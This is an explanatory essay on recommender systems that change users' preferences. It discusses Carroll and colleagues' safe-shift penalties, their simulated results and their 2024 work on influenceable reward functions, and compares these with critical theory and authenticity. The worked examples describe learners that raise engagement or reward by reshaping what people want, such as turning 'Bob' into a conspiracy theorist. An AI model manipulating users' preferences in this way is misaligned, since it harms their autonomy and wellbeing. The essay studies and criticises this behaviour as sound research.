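Their method starts from records of what users saw and what they chose. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her next preferences $u$. To turn this into a prediction that she will choose item $x$, the researchers assume a rule:

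$$P(x) \propto P(x \text{ in feed}) \times e^{\beta x^\top u}$$

A user is more likely to choose items that are common in her feed and items that suit her, and $\beta$ sets how consistently she follows her preferences. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices resemble the real ones. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the program lets that recommender pick a feed, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats. It then averages the results of many such simulations.

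Without some assumed rule, the same record would fit quite different preferences. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives the example of someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, or think them a waste of time but find this one eye-catching, or hate it and watch anyway. Or his spouse may have started talking to him. In tests on simulated users, Carroll and colleagues' estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong, but got worse as the error grew.

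### Safe shifts and the distance from them

The second task is to decide which changes are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues list a few ways a person's preferences could develop without much cause for concern, which they call safe shifts, and flag any recommender that leads users' preferences far from these. They don't try to define good and bad changes.

The simplest safe course is for preferences to stay as they were at the start, which is crude because people change anyway. The second is the "natural" course, ideally the one a user's preferences would take if she knew about all the content and fully controlled how her preferences developed. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers instead use the course her preferences would take if the service showed her random items.

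They measure the distance between the actual course and a safe one by

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$ from the feed of recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ represents her preferences under that recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents her preferences on the safe course. The formula compares how much she values the item with how much she would have valued it on the safe course.

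Suppose two numbers describe a listener's preferences at a single step, the first for familiar songs and the second for slow electronic tracks. Her preferences are (0.6, 0.8) under the recommender and would have been (0.96, 0.28) under a random feed. An electronic track, written (0, 1), is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.28 under the random feed, so the distance is 0.52.

If she hears a familiar song instead, written (1, 0), the result is $0.6 - 0.96 = -0.36$. A true distance can't be negative. The result depends on what the service plays as well as on how far her taste has moved, so a service that had changed her taste could escape the penalty by playing songs she would have liked anyway. The formula comes closer to measuring how much the service gains from the change than to measuring the change itself.

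Penalised training subtracts the distances from engagement. Write $r$ for an item's value to the user as she is, $r_0$ for its value by her initial preferences and $r_n$ for its value by her natural ones. If each distance has a weight of one third, the learner's target is

$$r - \tfrac{1}{3}(r - r_0) - \tfrac{1}{3}(r - r_n) = \tfrac{1}{3}(r + r_0 + r_n)$$

This gives the three values equal weight, as in the researchers' experiments. Suppose the listener's initial preferences were also (0.96, 0.28). Without the factor of one third, the electronic track scores $0.8 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 1.36$ and the familiar song $0.6 + 0.96 + 0.96 = 2.52$. The service therefore plays the familiar song, although the listener would rather hear the electronic track, because her initial and hypothetical preferences together outweigh her current ones. Carroll and colleagues describe the sum as a way of hedging between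 reasonable definitions of value, which is fair, but the listener might well consider it paternalistic.

### What penalised training achieved

The test of the method used simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. A thousand users start near 130 degrees and gradually adopt preferences that they expect their feeds to satisfy. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80 degrees, and most consistently near 270, and consistent users are easier for a recommender to engage. With a random feed, most users drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained with a long horizon drove them to 270.

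The table gives the total value of what users chose, judged by each set of preferences, for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users:

| Judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
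| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by giving people things they would earlier have considered worthless. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same way, but less. The penalty largely prevented this shift but reduced engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, but most companies would consider it substantial.

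The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so its 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. The result shows that a recommender could avoid the shift in this environment, but not that the users were better off. A second test, which trained recommenders only on the learned model of users, is more informative because a real company would have no access to its users' true preferences. Judged by the simulated users' true preferences, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 on the combined measure, compared with 3.36 without the penalty.

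The learned model also overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, at 8.91 instead of the actual 6.33, though it still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. A company relying on such a model could pick the better of two recommenders and still underestimate the harm done by the worse.

Carroll and colleagues made users more consistent in some places than in others so that the environment would reward manipulation. They say that not every real setting will have this property. As in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, the result depends on how people change.

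### Whether a random feed is neutral

A random feed has no aim, but it still influences people, as it did in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. Here too, the researchers' assumptions about people determined the direction of the "natural" course.

A random selection also depends on the catalogue. If 70% of a service's tracks are chart pop, about 70% of a random feed will be too, and musicians may have written some of those tracks so that an earlier recommender would promote them. Horkheimer and Adorno would regard such a feed as a random sample of the culture industry's products.

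Kalra's experiment suggests that few people would put up with such a feed for long, either. Without a recommender, the listener would have searched for music, asked her friends or turned on the radio. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) uses a more realistic comparison for suggestions about places to go. If a suggestion might well leave the user worse off, the recommender should either offer something safer or make no suggestion and let her make an "organic choice". But that choice may draw on habits that earlier recommendations helped to form.

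The random baseline also penalises discovery. A good recommender might introduce the listener to musicians that a random feed would have taken years to turn up, and her tastes would then depart from the natural course for reasons she would welcome. To be cautious, Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

### When the judge changes too

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked whose evaluation should count when the person who evaluates a system is changing. They add a person's cognitive state, $\theta$, to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process:

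$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first expression gives the probability that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and of the person. The second is her reward function, which describes how she evaluates actions while in state $\theta$. This function changes as she does, whereas the reward in Evans and Kasirzadeh's model is fixed. Each version of her also has views about how the system should treat the others. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every possible version of her.

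In their main example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is in his natural state. He evaluates the two actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes Bob's total rating of its actions over three steps, and he rates each action at the time. Doing nothing scores $10 + 10 + 10 = 30$. Showing him conspiracy theories scores $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, because he hates them at first and then comes to love them. The best policy is therefore to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Over two steps the totals are 20 and 0, so a system with that shorter horizon would do nothing. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning have a similar objective, since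 each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

The 2024 paper compares eight notions of what the system should aim for:

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Bob, starting natural, over three steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His at each step | Influenced | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His at the end, applied to every step | Influenced | Lets the system shape its own judge |
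| Initial reward | His at the start | Left alone | Locks in the preferences he started with |
| Natural shifts reward | His as it would have been without the system | Left alone | Can't improve on the natural course, and may still allow harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | His at each step, but the system may not alter the natural course | Left alone | Forbids helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | His now, for the next action only | Left alone | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can do |
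| Privileged reward | That of one version of him, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Designers must decide which Bob is right |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each with a veto | Left alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

Final reward is the most permissive. Even over a single step it favours influencing Bob, because afterwards he would rate the action at 100.

Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts out in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers, it influences him again. Initial reward can also make people miserable. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which he later rates at −10 a step. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept the ambition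 if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues count both their own 2022 method and Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives as close to natural shifts reward.

Myopic reward fails with clickbait because it includes the user's initial enjoyment but not her later disillusionment with everything the service offers. A learner that looks only one step ahead will therefore recommend clickbait.

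ParetoUD, which the researchers devised, allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This protects Natural Bob, who can veto any policy he rates below doing nothing. But in the earlier example of three evenings of music, if playing familiar songs counts as doing nothing, the listener can also veto a taste she would have been glad to acquire. On the first evening, she would finish a familiar song with probability 0.6 and an electronic track with probability 0.4, so by her standards that evening, three familiar songs are worth 1.8 finishes and three electronic tracks only 1.2. By the same reasoning, a child could veto poetry lessons. The listener might want to broaden her taste even if it meant some sacrifice, but as Carroll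 and colleagues acknowledge, the model can't directly represent a preference about how her own preferences change.

A last example suggests that no further notion of this kind would solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her, she feels energetic and wants to be nudged in future, even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike.

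The researchers doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice, though more complete numbers, gathered by careful questioning, might distinguish a false belief from a burst of energy. They also don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. Somebody still has to judge what kind of change each person has undergone, and the formula was supposed to replace that judgement.

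### Asking the person

Some philosophers doubt that recommender research has a sound idea of preference. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that researchers justify recommenders by saying that they satisfy preferences, without having a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. This would be a problem even if nobody's tastes changed. It also affects the safe-shift method, which adds up how well items match three sets of preferences and uses this combined score as a stand-in for true value.

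Brown proposes a standard based on authenticity. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he distinguishes what people want from what they want to want. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents may want to go to work each morning without endorsing that desire on reflection. For Brown, authenticity involves understanding oneself and acting on desires one endorses. He argues that feeds make it harder for people to act on desires they endorse because feeds rely on behaviour, which reveals little about what people endorse.

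Feeds can help with the second, however. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". But people can also misread their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she behaves like one and starts avoiding her relatives. The service may have chosen those posts only because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to ask users what they would like to see and to explain their recommendations.

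This suggests another test. The company could tell the listener how it chose her music and how that affected her taste, then ask whether she is happy with the result. This improves on the random feed in one way, because the judge is a real person rather than a simulated one. It should detect preferences that last only while people don't know where they came from. But influenced Bob would pass, because he would say he was grateful. Marcuse's objection applies here, since whatever changed the preference may also have changed the standards the person judges it by.

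Asking people as a group may help with decisions about the whole service. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that recommenders for social good should get their goals from a democratic process, with users and creators as full co-designers. This is a good answer to the charge that experts are imposing their tastes, although a majority can be paternalistic too.

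*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm, rather than with anyone's preferences. For example, a rule against spreading falsehoods to hold people's attention would protect Bob and still let the trainer nudge Diana, without anyone having to decide which Bob is the real one. People with very different tastes might agree on such a rule. The rule wouldn't settle the listener's case, because the service told her nothing false.

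### Two starting points

Critical theorists doubt every preference formed under present conditions. Machine-learning researchers mostly start from the preferences a user has now, or had when the records begin, and try to guard against further interference.

The second approach can protect a manufactured preference. If a service shaped a user's taste before its records of her begin, her "initial" preferences include that taste, and a penalised recommender would help to preserve it. Carroll and colleagues have a method for inferring a user's earlier preferences from her later choices, but it reaches back only to the first recorded interaction. The 2024 paper describes this situation in its example of Bob, who has already been influenced and whom the system keeps that way. Marcuse had the same reason for not taking people's present wants as the standard, and here the problem appears in mathematical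 form in research that was trying to solve a different one.

Critical theorists avoid this problem, but they have trouble judging any particular change. If the listener's tastes in January were as suspect as her tastes in June, they have no firm basis for calling the change a loss. Carroll and colleagues' method can at least estimate how far her tastes moved and how much the service gained as a result, but not whether her January tastes were her own.

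Both approaches also appeal to a condition without the influence, which neither can describe very well. For Adorno, it is a classless society. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system always has the option of doing nothing, but concede that this option can be hard to define. In their clickbait example, they count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A music service also lacks a neutral option, except by playing nothing. It can, however, compare two playlists it could actually offer, find out how each one changes people, and ask listeners who know about both effects which they would accept.
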